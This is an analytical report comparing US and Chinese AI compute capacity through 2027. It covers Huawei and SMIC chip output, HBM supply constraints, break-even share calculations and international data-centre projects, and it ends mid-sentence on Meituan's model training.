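When DeepSeek released its V4 model in 2026, it said the model was about three to six months behind the world's best. The company has an interest in a flattering estimate, but other estimates of the gap between the two countries are similar. Part of the explanation may be distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. IFP considers it a major reason Chinese models have stayed close, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. China rejects American accusations that its developers do this maliciously. Distillation could help Chinese developers follow American ones cheaply, but only after someone else has built a better model.

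Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and its chief executive until November 2026, made a broader case in an April interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the passages Futurum quotes, he said that China had half of the world's AI researchers and empty but fully powered data centres, and that its chipmakers would advance beyond 7 nanometres. He pointed out that Huawei had just had the best year in its history. He still thought Nvidia's chips were better, but argued that export controls were handing the Chinese market to Nvidia's competitors. In May, according to Forkast, he said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" that market to Huawei.

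Huang had a large commercial interest in this argument. He owned about 3.61 per cent of Nvidia and had pushed to keep its access to Chinese customers, according to Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026). Futurum finds him credible because he had the most to lose from Chinese competition, but persuading Washington that the controls were futile could let Nvidia sell more chips to China. His claim about researchers supports the idea that China can do more with less compute, but his claim about empty data centres is better evidence that China is short of chips.

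### Factual points in dispute

- How many complete chips China can make by the end of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects plenty of logic dies, but Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.
- How far Chinese HBM is behind. Futurum says one generation, Epoch AI two.
- When SMIC will be able to make 5-nanometre chips in quantity. Futurum expects this by the end of 2027. Epoch AI doubts that SMIC can get beyond that level before 2030.
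- How much of their rated speed Huawei's large systems deliver in real use.
- How much foreign compute China can still buy, smuggle or rent. IFP expects American-designed chips to provide about 65 per cent of the compute available to China in 2027.
- Whether American companies will have large numbers of chips that they cannot power before the end of 2027.
- How much compute Chinese developers can save through distillation and better research, and whether this will still be enough if the gap in compute widens.
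- When China will have its own EUV machines. The forecast's author thought it might have them by about 2030, while JPMorgan's analysts expect no Chinese company to threaten ASML for at least a decade.

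## How much compute each country holds now, and what would change the majority by the end of 2027

The world had between 17 and 20 million H100e of AI compute at the start of 2026 and will probably have almost 50 million by the end of the year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the lower starting figure, 17.1 million. The higher one follows from Epoch AI's estimate that Google's 5 million H100e made up about a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025.

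Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). Annual additions rose about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia began selling the H100 in large numbers, but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Total capacity could grow faster than additions for a few years because it was so small before 2023, but the two rates are now converging. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not consider them statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

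Two rough methods both put additions in 2026 at about 30 million H100e. The first starts from growth in 2025. If the stock grew 3.3-fold that year to 17.1 million, about 12 million of it was new, and additions 2.5 times as large in 2026 would be 30 million. The second adds up chipmakers' output. Nvidia should make 23 million this year and Huawei 0.9 million. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 1 million in the second quarter and 2 million in the third, which suggests roughly 6 million for the year. These total about 30 million, not counting Amazon and AMD.

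The stock at the end of 2026 should therefore be 47 to 50 million H100e. Another year of 2.5-fold growth would add 75 million in 2027, bringing the total to more than 120 million, above Dean's projection of 100 million. The lower estimate of 80 to 90 million assumes a stock of 20 million in May 2026, but the 20 million probably describes chips delivered by the end of 2025. Doubling every nine months from that earlier date gives about 127 million by the end of 2027.

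### Measured national shares

The United States holds well over half of this compute by every measurement, while estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 per cent. Epoch AI has estimated national shares from a list of large AI chip clusters, from data on which companies own the chips, and from customs records. The market research firm IDC tracks spending on AI servers and storage, and IT-Online's *AI infrastructure spending is breaking records* (2026) reports IDC's figures for 2025.

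| Method | Period | What it counts | United States | China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | May 2025 | Location | about 75% | 15% | Covers a small part of the world's compute |
| Chip owners | End of 2025 | Ownership | over 70% for five companies alone | just over 5% | Leaves out smuggled chips |
| Chip imports | January 2022 to June 2026 | Location | 72% | about 10% | Leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |
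| Spending | 2025 | Dollars | 76% | 12% | A dollar buys less compute in China |

The cluster list is the oldest and least complete of these sources. Epoch AI compiles it from public information about individual sites, and Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*, a short news brief, estimates that it covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance. China's measured share therefore depends heavily on which clusters become public. If the list contained a tenth of American compute and a fifth of Chinese compute, China would look twice as large relative to the United States as it is. The list could also understate China's share. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Because it is so incomplete, the list only weakly supports the AI Futures Project's figure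 of 15 per cent.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers much more than the cluster data. It divides the estimated sales of all leading chips among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Most Chinese purchases can be identified by the type of chip, since Chinese companies buy nearly all of Huawei's chips and nearly all of the weaker models that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export rules. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would raise China's share at the end of 2025 from 5 per cent to 8 or 9. China's owned share has also been falling, which may explain part of the difference from the older cluster figure.

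Epoch AI found that China has recorded server imports from Malaysia that do not appear in Malaysia's export figures, so the import data may include some smuggled servers. China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number over the period, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch AI's results in more detail. Those chips supplied less than 10 per cent of the compute, so the average chip in China was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

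China's share rises again if it includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's April 2026 count, which includes this compute, came to roughly 2.8 million H100e, or about 12 per cent of the world's stock at the time. A second ChinaTalk writer separately reached roughly the same figure by estimating how much compute China's AI models would need for training and daily use. The agreement gives the estimate some support, though ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within a factor of ten.

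ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November, uses a new model in which rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports a similar estimate from IFP of 24 per cent for the end of 2026. ChinaTalk puts the rented chips at roughly 1.2 million H100e, which implies that China can use about 6 million in all. China seems unlikely to have added 3 million in seven months. Huawei's output for the whole year is less than a million, and the data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants added about 0.7 million between January and October, so much of the increase probably comes from the change of model. Even 6 million would be only 12 or 13 per cent of the world's compute, slightly below the AI Futures Project's forecast.

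### Why China's share is larger in gigawatts

In gigawatts, China has 11.5 per cent of the world's AI compute, against about 5 per cent in H100e, according to the compute forecast in *Europe 2031*. Both figures come from Epoch AI's ownership data, so they describe the same chips. They can both be right only if Chinese-owned chips use about 2.5 times as much power for each H100e as everyone else's:

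(11.5 ÷ 5) ÷ (88.5 ÷ 95) ≈ 2.5

China gets less computing from each watt, partly because SMIC uses an older manufacturing process. The Nvidia chips designed for China probably add to the difference, since Nvidia cut their arithmetic speed by more than their power use. Measuring each country's share in gigawatts therefore makes China's computing capacity look more than twice as large as it is, though the measure is useful for planning electricity supply.

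Gigawatt figures can also refer to either a whole data centre or only its chips. The AI Index puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, but Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* explains that the chips account for only 11.8 of these. Cooling, networking and other equipment use the rest. A country that announces a one-gigawatt data centre may therefore be planning for only about 400 megawatts of chips.

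The number of data centres is an even less informative measure. The AI Index reports that the United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, but a small server hall counts the same as a campus with hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

### The break-even share

Whether the United States still has a majority at the end of 2027 depends on how much of next year's new compute it gets. Let S be the world's stock at the end of 2026, u the US share of that stock, and F the compute added worldwide in 2027. The United States keeps half of the total if its share of the additions is at least

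(0.5(S + F) − uS) ÷ F

The numerator is the compute the United States still needs to reach half of the final total. Suppose the world has 45 million H100e now (S) and adds 65 million (F), and the United States holds 72 per cent of the current stock (u). Half of the final total is 55 million, and the United States already has 32.4 million. It therefore needs 22.6 million of the 65 million added, or about 35 per cent.

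Newer data suggests slightly higher values for all three. The US share of the stock is probably rising, because the country has been taking a growing share of new chips:

| Period | US share of new AI compute |
|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 | 60–63% a year |
| 2025 | about 72% |
| First half of 2026 | 78% |

These figures come from Banyan Hill, which is not an ideal source, but they fit Epoch AI's published total. The world added roughly 5 million H100e before 2025, 12 million in 2025 and another 12 million in the first half of 2026. Weighting the yearly shares by these amounts gives the United States about 73 per cent of the total, close to Epoch AI's 72. If it also gets 78 per cent of the chips delivered in the second half of 2026, it will have about 74 per cent of the total at the end of the year.

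With a stock of 48 million, additions of 75 million and a US share of 74 per cent, the break-even is again about 35 per cent. The table below gives the break-even under other assumptions. A starting share of 65 per cent allows for a large error in the customs data. A starting share of 80 per cent is closer to the US share if compute is counted by ownership, since five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's compute and other American companies, such as CoreWeave, own some of the rest.

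| Compute added worldwide in 2027 | US starts with 65% | US starts with 74% | US starts with 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million H100e (1.5 times 2026) | 34% | 24% | 18% |
| 75 million H100e (2.5 times 2026) | 40% | 35% | 31% |
| 90 million H100e (3 times 2026) | 42% | 37% | 34% |

Even in the least favourable case, the US share of new compute would have to fall from 78 per cent to 42 per cent in a single year for the United States to lose its majority. If the United States starts the year with a majority, it keeps that majority as long as it adds at least half of the new compute, however fast the world's total grows.

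A collapse in chip production would make the US majority safer for a time. If the world added less than about 23 million H100e in 2027, the United States would keep more than half of the total even if it added no chips. If a war over Taiwan cut off American supplies, the rest of the world would have to get that much compute from other sources to end the US majority within the year. That is about 26 times what Huawei is making in 2026.

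### What China would have to add

Matching the American stock would be much harder for China than ending the American majority. By location, the United States should have about 35.5 million H100e at the end of 2026. China would have 4.8 million if it still held 10 per cent, which is generous, since its share is probably falling. How much it would have to add in 2027 depends on what happens to American purchases:

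| Assumption for 2027 | China's required additions | Multiple of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| The United States adds nothing | 31 million H100e | 35 |
| China gets chips that would otherwise go to the United States | 48 million H100e | 55 |
| The United States gets 78% of 75 million | 89 million H100e | 101 |

The last row is impossible if the world adds only 75 million in total. The middle row assumes that other countries take 12 per cent of that, leaving 66 million for the United States and China. The two would hold equal amounts at the end of the year if China added 48 million and the United States 18 million, so China would need 64 per cent of all the AI compute added worldwide. On the same assumptions, China would need 33 million just to add as much as the United States that year.

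China's official plans are far smaller. Its industry ministry wants the country to have 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030, supported by $532 billion of investment over five years (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). An exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. The target equals about 5 million H100e if the ministry is counting 8-bit operations, or about 10 million if it is counting 16-bit operations, which the H100 performs at half the speed. Even the larger figure is less than a third of what the United States will probably have at the end of this year. Chinese companies may well exceed the target, but the ministry does not appear to be planning to match the United States by 2030, let alone by the end of 2027.

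### Growth in the Gulf, Asia and Europe

The United States could also lose its majority if many other countries added compute at once. With a US break-even share of 35 per cent of the compute added in 2027, the rest of the world would need about 49 million of the 75 million H100e added that year. China's factories could supply only a few million of these, so nearly all would have to be American-designed chips going to data centres outside the United States.

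Few of the largest projects outside the United States and China will be ready by the end of 2027. The table shows big sites from Epoch AI's cluster list, with their opening dates as planned in 2025. Epoch AI estimated most of the compute figures from each site's power and expected opening date, and describes several as very rough.

| Project | Country | Power | H100e | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
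| Reliance, Jamnagar | India | 1 GW | 1.1 million | 2027 |
| Fluidstack campus | France | 1 GW | 1.3 million | 2028 |
| South-west Korea | South Korea | 3 GW | 5.1 million | 2028 |
| Neom, first phase | Saudi Arabia | 0.3 GW | 0.5 million | 2028 |
| Stargate UAE, second phase | United Arab Emirates | 1 GW | 2.5 million | 2029 |
| Humain, second phase | Saudi Arabia | 0.5 GW | 1.5 million | 2030 |
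| Full Abu Dhabi campus, including Stargate | United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | 20 million | 2030 |

Only the Indian project is due before the forecast ends, and it would hold about 1.5 per cent of the compute the world is likely to add in 2027. Smaller sites and the first phases of the Gulf projects will open sooner, but far too few to end the American majority. The sites Epoch AI lists for 2027 need between 0.4 and 0.9 kilowatts for each H100e. At those rates, 49 million H100e would require 21 to 45 gigawatts of new data centres outside the United States in one year. *Europe 2031* counts almost 24 gigawatts in the largest projects announced in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, and many of these will not open until around 2030.

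Compute in Southeast Asia is growing quickly from a small base. The sites in Malaysia and Indonesia with likely Chinese tenants added 0.7 million H100e, less than 3 per cent of the world's additions over the same months. Since November, US rules have required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but they exempt buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments. The rules may therefore slow building by local and Chinese companies while American companies continue to build.

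In that case the American share could fall by location but hold steady by ownership. The Gulf has a similar arrangement, in which the Emirati company G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus, but American companies will help operate it and OpenAI is to use part of it. Chips there count against the US majority only when compute is measured by location. That measure is therefore the most likely to show the United States losing ground, but even by that measure the American share was rising in the first half of 2026.

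Data-centre leases are an early sign of where computing capacity will grow. Companies worldwide leased a record 18 gigawatts of data-centre power in the third quarter of 2026, according to the consultancy DatacenterHawk, cited in TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity*. The four busiest markets were all in North America, and Melbourne was fifth. The Asia-Pacific region leased more in that quarter than in the whole of 2025. These figures cover all data centres, not only those used for AI. Companies can also sign leases long before chips are installed, so the figures are better evidence about 2028 than about 2027.

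### Projections beyond 2027

The *Europe 2031* forecast expects the United States to keep a large majority of AI compute into the next decade. It projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031, with annual growth slowing from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold as a shortage of EUV machines limits chip production. To check this projection, it estimates that the world's roughly 700 EUV machines in 2031 could in theory have produced AI chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts by then if they had made nothing else. Using half of that capacity for AI would give 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly more than the projected 370.

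The scenario's authors built their European estimate from a database of known and announced sites of at least 10 megawatts. It shows about 2 gigawatts in Europe at the end of 2026 and almost 21 in 2031. They took China's share from the AI Futures Project, so it is not an independent test of that group's forecast. They also considered a future in which Europe pursues a much more ambitious compute policy:

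| Share of world AI compute in 2031, by power | Default | Ambitious European policy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | just under 70% | about 60% |
| China | around 15% | 13–14% |
| Europe | slightly above 5% | 15% |
| Other countries | around 11% | slightly less than 11% |

In the default case, Europe's share rises from 5 per cent to 8 per cent in 2028, then falls because the rest of the world builds faster. Under the ambitious policy, Europe would gain share mostly at the expense of the United States, but much of the extra European capacity would not open until 2030 or 2031.

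IDC similarly forecasts that the United States will account for about 78 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure spending in 2029 and China about 15 per cent. It expects the combined share of all other countries to fall from about 12 per cent in 2025 to 6 per cent in 2029, whereas *Europe 2031* projects that Europe and the other countries will have about 16 per cent of the compute in 2031. Part of the gap may come from IDC measuring spending while *Europe 2031* includes announced projects that may never open.

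## How many AI chips China can make by the end of 2027

China would have to add about 33 million H100e in 2027 to match what the United States is likely to add that year. Its own factories will probably produce one to two million. Huawei will make most of them, so the total depends mainly on how many chips Huawei can finish and how powerful they are.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei does not publish production figures, so Epoch AI estimates its chip output from its memory supply. It can do this because every AI chip needs a known amount of memory and Huawei has only a few sources. Epoch's September 2026 model estimates how much memory Huawei gets from each source, identifies which chip that memory fits, and divides by the amount each chip needs. It then converts the chip counts into H100e.

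| Source of memory | Chip | Chips made in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 0.38 million |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 0.33 million |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 0.51 | 0.12 million |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 0.51 | 0.04 million |
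| All sources | | 1.5 million | | 0.87 million |

The older 910C has no native 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's. Blablová and Rahman put that speed at about 752 trillion operations per second, against 989 trillion for the H100, so each 910C counts as 0.76 H100e. The rows add up to slightly less than Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100e, perhaps because Epoch AI uses a slightly higher speed for the 910C. That total is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, and the share is only 6 per cent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

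Huawei's new chips do less arithmetic than the 910C. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 chips in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs, the full shipment came to about 0.55 million H100e. On these figures, Huawei's output has grown this year by about 86 per cent in chips but only 60 per cent in compute.

Foreign memory still accounts for about two-fifths of that compute, and most of this memory comes from the stockpile. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks that China gathered in 2024, or 10.4 million. The chips it made in late 2024 and 2025 contained about 6.1 million stacks, but making them used roughly 7.6 million because a fifth of packages fail. At eight stacks per chip and the same failure rate, the remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 910Cs. HBM smuggled in 2025 replaced some of the stockpile, leaving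 enough for another 150,000.

The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the model. Epoch AI infers them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, and assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte. SemiAnalysis, which exposed the scheme, had concluded in September 2025 that this route had since closed, though it thought there might be others. But the 80,000 chips that Epoch AI attributes to smuggling in 2026 account for about 5 per cent of Huawei's compute, so removing them would change little.

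Press reports fit the rest of the estimate. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips this year. According to Mint's article *China's Nvidia alternative?*, Bloomberg's sources expected a few hundred thousand 950DTs. Epoch AI's figure for the 950DT is 320,000.

The type of memory in the 950PR is less clear. Huawei calls it its own HBM, and the Russian article *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) repeats that label. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type of memory common in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. This choice of memory let Huawei make twice as many chips in 2026 as it could have with HBM alone. The 950PR is suited to reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but less suited to writing the answer, which requires repeatedly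 moving the model's data out of memory.

### Why memory runs short before logic dies

In 2025, Huawei already had more logic dies than it could pair with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to produce enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but thought Huawei would leave many of these chips unfinished because it lacked HBM. Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. In trade talks, China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines, which suggests Chinese officials also saw HBM as the bottleneck.

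Samsung alone sent China 11.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the 2024 export controls took effect, including 7 million in the month between their announcement and enforcement. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what is left by the end of 2026. In late November 2026, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 also described China's foreign HBM stocks as dwindling (*華為攻HBM晶片叫陣韓廠 明年新一款高頻寬記憶體產品將亮相*).

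The Chinese memory maker CXMT is increasing production, but started from almost nothing. These are the monthly wafer figures that Epoch AI takes from SemiAnalysis, along with Huawei's assumed share of the resulting HBM:

| End of year | CXMT wafers per month used for HBM | Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 70% |

A smaller company, XMC, adds about a tenth as much, and the model gives all of it to Huawei.

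CXMT makes plenty of ordinary memory, but HBM took only about 9 per cent of its wafer capacity in 2026 and should take 13 per cent in 2027. To convert more lines to HBM, CXMT needs equipment that etches vertical connections through each die, and it or its partners must stack the dies without damaging them. SemiAnalysis found that CXMT had hoarded years' worth of tools and could still buy some of the important ones from Japan, so export controls may slow the conversion but probably won't stop it. CXMT's other customers include Tencent, which has a long-term contract, and ByteDance, which has signed a $7 billion supply agreement according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026).

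Chinese HBM is also less advanced than Huawei's advertised specifications imply. Huawei lists the 950DT with 144 gigabytes of memory, but Epoch AI expects the chips shipping in 2026 to have 96. CXMT can probably mass-produce stacks of eight memory dies but not yet stacks of twelve.

Huawei is working on a different design. The advance programme of a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027 lists a Huawei paper on HBM with a 4,096-bit interface, twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard. Huawei bonds five whole wafers together instead of linking separate dies with vertical connections and tiny solder bumps. This shortens the distance data travels, but a fault in any layer can ruin a stack. If 90 per cent of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59 per cent of five-layer stacks would. The paper may show that Huawei can build such memory, but not that anyone can make millions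 of stacks in 2027.

### What Huawei could make in 2027

We can roughly estimate 2027 production using Epoch AI's inputs. A chip takes about five months to finish after its HBM wafer enters production, so chips finished in 2027 will come from wafers started between August 2026 and July 2027. If CXMT's output rises steadily between the year-end figures above, it would start about 385,000 HBM wafers in those months, roughly four times as many as for the 2026 chips. Huawei would get a smaller share of these wafers than of the earlier ones, so its supply would grow about 3.8-fold.

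The amount of compute this produces depends on which chips Huawei makes. In 2026 it has enough Chinese HBM for 240,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each, or 23 million gigabytes. A 3.8-fold increase would give it about 87 million:

| If all the Chinese HBM goes into | Memory per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 96 GB | 910,000 | 0.46 million |
| Ascend 960 | 288 GB | 300,000 | 0.30 million |

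The Ascend 960 should have twice the arithmetic speed of the 950DT but needs three times the memory. While HBM is scarce, switching to the newer chip would reduce Huawei's total compute, though the early launch of the 960DT may help customers who need powerful individual chips. Huawei plans to follow the 960DT with the 960PR in the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

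Fewer defects in CXMT's memory could raise Huawei's output from Chinese HBM to about 0.6 million H100e. The estimate for all sources also has to include lower-bandwidth memory and smuggling:

| Source of memory | Low case for 2027 | High case for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 0.3 million H100e | 0.6 million H100e |
| Lower-bandwidth Chinese memory | 0.38 million | 0.76 million |
| Foreign stockpile | 0 | 0 |
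| Smuggled HBM | 0.04 million | 0.1 million |
| All sources | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

The low case assumes that Huawei makes as many chips with lower-bandwidth memory as in 2026 and that smuggling stays the same. The high case assumes twice as many of those chips and as much smuggled HBM as in 2025. These are plausible ranges, not statistical confidence intervals. Huawei's output could fall slightly in 2027 despite growth at CXMT, because the stockpile provided more than a third of its compute in 2026.

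A surge in smuggling could push output above the high case. Each additional million H100e would take two million 950DTs and about 8 million stacks of HBM, more than Samsung shipped in the rush of December 2024. Smuggling that much memory would be difficult to hide, though it would cost only about $3 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price.

Epoch AI projects that in every year through 2028, Nvidia's output will be more than 20 times what Huawei can produce using Chinese HBM alone, even across its confidence intervals. It estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100e in 2026 and almost 100 million in 2028, which implies about 47 million in 2027 if output grows at the same rate in both years. Huawei's output from all sources would then be 1.5 to 3 per cent of Nvidia's that year.

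### How many logic dies SMIC can make

SMIC would become the bottleneck if China solved its memory shortage. SMIC has no EUV machines, and Blablová and Rahman cited reports that fewer than half of its 7-nanometre dies worked, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC.

Large dies make the problem worse because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the share of dies that work is

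yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. This implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre, which would give the following results for larger dies on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, ignoring losses at the edge:

| Die | Area | Share that work | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
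| Phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% | 361 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 35% | 62 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 18% | 19 |

Each Ascend chip needs two dies, so one wafer would provide enough dies for 31 of the newer chips but only 9 of the older ones. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller. The company gave up some arithmetic speed per chip but can make far more chips from the same number of wafers.

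Even at these poor yields, SMIC has enough capacity to make Huawei's 2026 AI chips, which would need about 80,000 wafers, or 6,700 a month. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Phone chips and other AI chips compete for this capacity, but Huawei's AI chips would need only about a ninth of it in 2026. Huawei is also building its own factories. The newsletter Geopolitechs relays a *Financial Times* report that three of them could together produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did in 2025.

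SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, or about 3.8 million H100e, with enough HBM for all of SMIC's advanced dies. SMIC's planned expansion would raise this to around 5 million H100e in 2027, or 7 per cent of the 75 million that the world may add. Unlimited memory would therefore let China make many more chips, but still far fewer than the 33 million H100e it needs to match American additions.

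SMIC also produces chips slowly. It takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. A wafer started after April 2027 will probably not become a chip until 2028. New factories would have to open and yields improve within the next few months to affect the forecast.

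### Other Chinese chip designers

Cambricon is the largest Chinese AI chip designer after Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void* reported that the company expected to make 142,000 chips in 2025. It wanted to deliver 500,000 in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its most advanced models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. But TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for SMIC's production lines could sharply limit this growth, and Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reported that Cambricon also faced a shortage of HBM.

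Other suppliers are smaller or publish less. Cunningham reports that Iluvatar CoreX had delivered about 52,000 chips by mid-2025 and that Biren had more than 10,000 in use. Alibaba and Baidu design their own AI chips, Baidu through its subsidiary Kunlunxin. Moore Threads, Enflame, MetaX and Hygon sell AI chips to other companies. Epoch AI's sales database now covers Cambricon, based on Cambricon's 2025 annual report, but still leaves out these smaller designers.

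These companies' targets can't simply be added to Huawei's, because the companies all compete for the same Chinese HBM and many of the same wafers, so one company's growth may reduce another's. Epoch AI accounts for this in its production model by allocating 25 per cent of CXMT's HBM to other designers in 2026 and 30 per cent in 2027. If Huawei makes 70 to 80 per cent of China's domestic AI compute, its 0.7 to 1.5 million H100e in 2027 implies a national total of roughly 1 to 2 million, or 1 to 3 per cent of what the world is likely to add.

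### Why other estimates differ

SemiAnalysis predicted in September 2025 that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's later estimate is higher, at 1.5 million, mainly because Huawei put lower-bandwidth memory in half of its chips. SemiAnalysis had considered such chips but thought them unsuitable for the leading language models. The two organisations broadly agree on how much HBM China will make. SemiAnalysis expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects enough for 240,000 950DTs. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' figures for CXMT's wafers.

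McGuire forecast 2 million Huawei chips for 2027 in his median case and 4 million in his aggressive one. The 2027 range above corresponds to 1.1 to 2.9 million chips, depending on the mix, so his median case is near the middle. Reaching 4 million would require much more HBM than CXMT is likely to supply, or a large increase in chips that don't use HBM.

Huawei's forecasts are available mostly in dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a *Financial Times* report that the company expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. This is a 60 per cent increase, the same as the estimated growth in its compute. The forecast was made soon after the 950PR entered mass production, and Huawei has since raised some of its prices, so it may be too low.

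Bernstein's forecast that Chinese companies will make $39 billion worth of AI chips in 2027 also looks less optimistic when converted into compute. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT, which works out to $40,000 per H100e. At that price, $39 billion would buy about a million H100e. At about $13,600 per H100e, the average price implied by Huawei's 2026 revenue forecast, it would buy almost three million.

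### Whether large systems make up for weak chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, built from Ascend 910Cs, has almost twice the 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's 72-chip equivalent, the GB200 NVL72, as well as 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Each Huawei chip is only about a third as fast as Nvidia's, but the system has more than five times as many.

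Huawei's network also stays fast at this size. Any two chips can exchange data at 0.4 terabytes per second, even when all the chips communicate at once. Nvidia's chips exchange data at 0.9 terabytes per second within a group of 72, but at only about 0.1 terabytes per second between groups. Huawei can therefore spread a large model over more chips before it has to use a much slower network.

Huawei's new Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects 8,192 chips. Each rack connects 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches connects the eight groups. Each chip can send 1 terabyte per second into this network, slightly more than a chip in Nvidia's current system, but much less may reach a distant chip because the links are shared.

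Huawei has not published the system's bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other half. The system should work best when programmers can keep most communication between nearby chips. One promising use is running mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many smaller networks and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading these networks over many chips reduces each chip's work, and most of the messages between the chips are very short.

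A full SuperPoD is rated at about 4,100 H100e, the same as fifteen racks of 72 average Nvidia chips from 2026. Huawei's entire 2026 output of 950DTs would fill 39 SuperPoDs. A larger version with 15,488 chips is due at the end of 2027, too late to affect the forecast much.

Cunningham compared Huawei's 950DT with Nvidia's GB300 on different kinds of work. His figures come partly from his own model, so they are less reliable than measurements on working systems:

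| Comparison | Huawei chips needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Raw arithmetic | about 5 |
| Running models | 3 to 5 |
| Training leading models | 8 to 10 |

H100e therefore somewhat understates Huawei's ability to run models and overstates its ability to train them. Cunningham's more precise estimate for running models is about three Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip. Applying his ratios to Nvidia's 26-fold lead in total output suggests an effective gap of about 16-fold for running models and 42- to 52-fold for training. The calculation is rough because Nvidia also sells newer chips than the GB300, but good systems do not bring Huawei's total output close to Nvidia's.

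They do seem good enough for a Chinese company to train a large model without Nvidia. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), but only about 48 billion are active for each token. Cunningham estimates the arithmetic by multiplying six operations by the active parameters and the 35 trillion training tokens:

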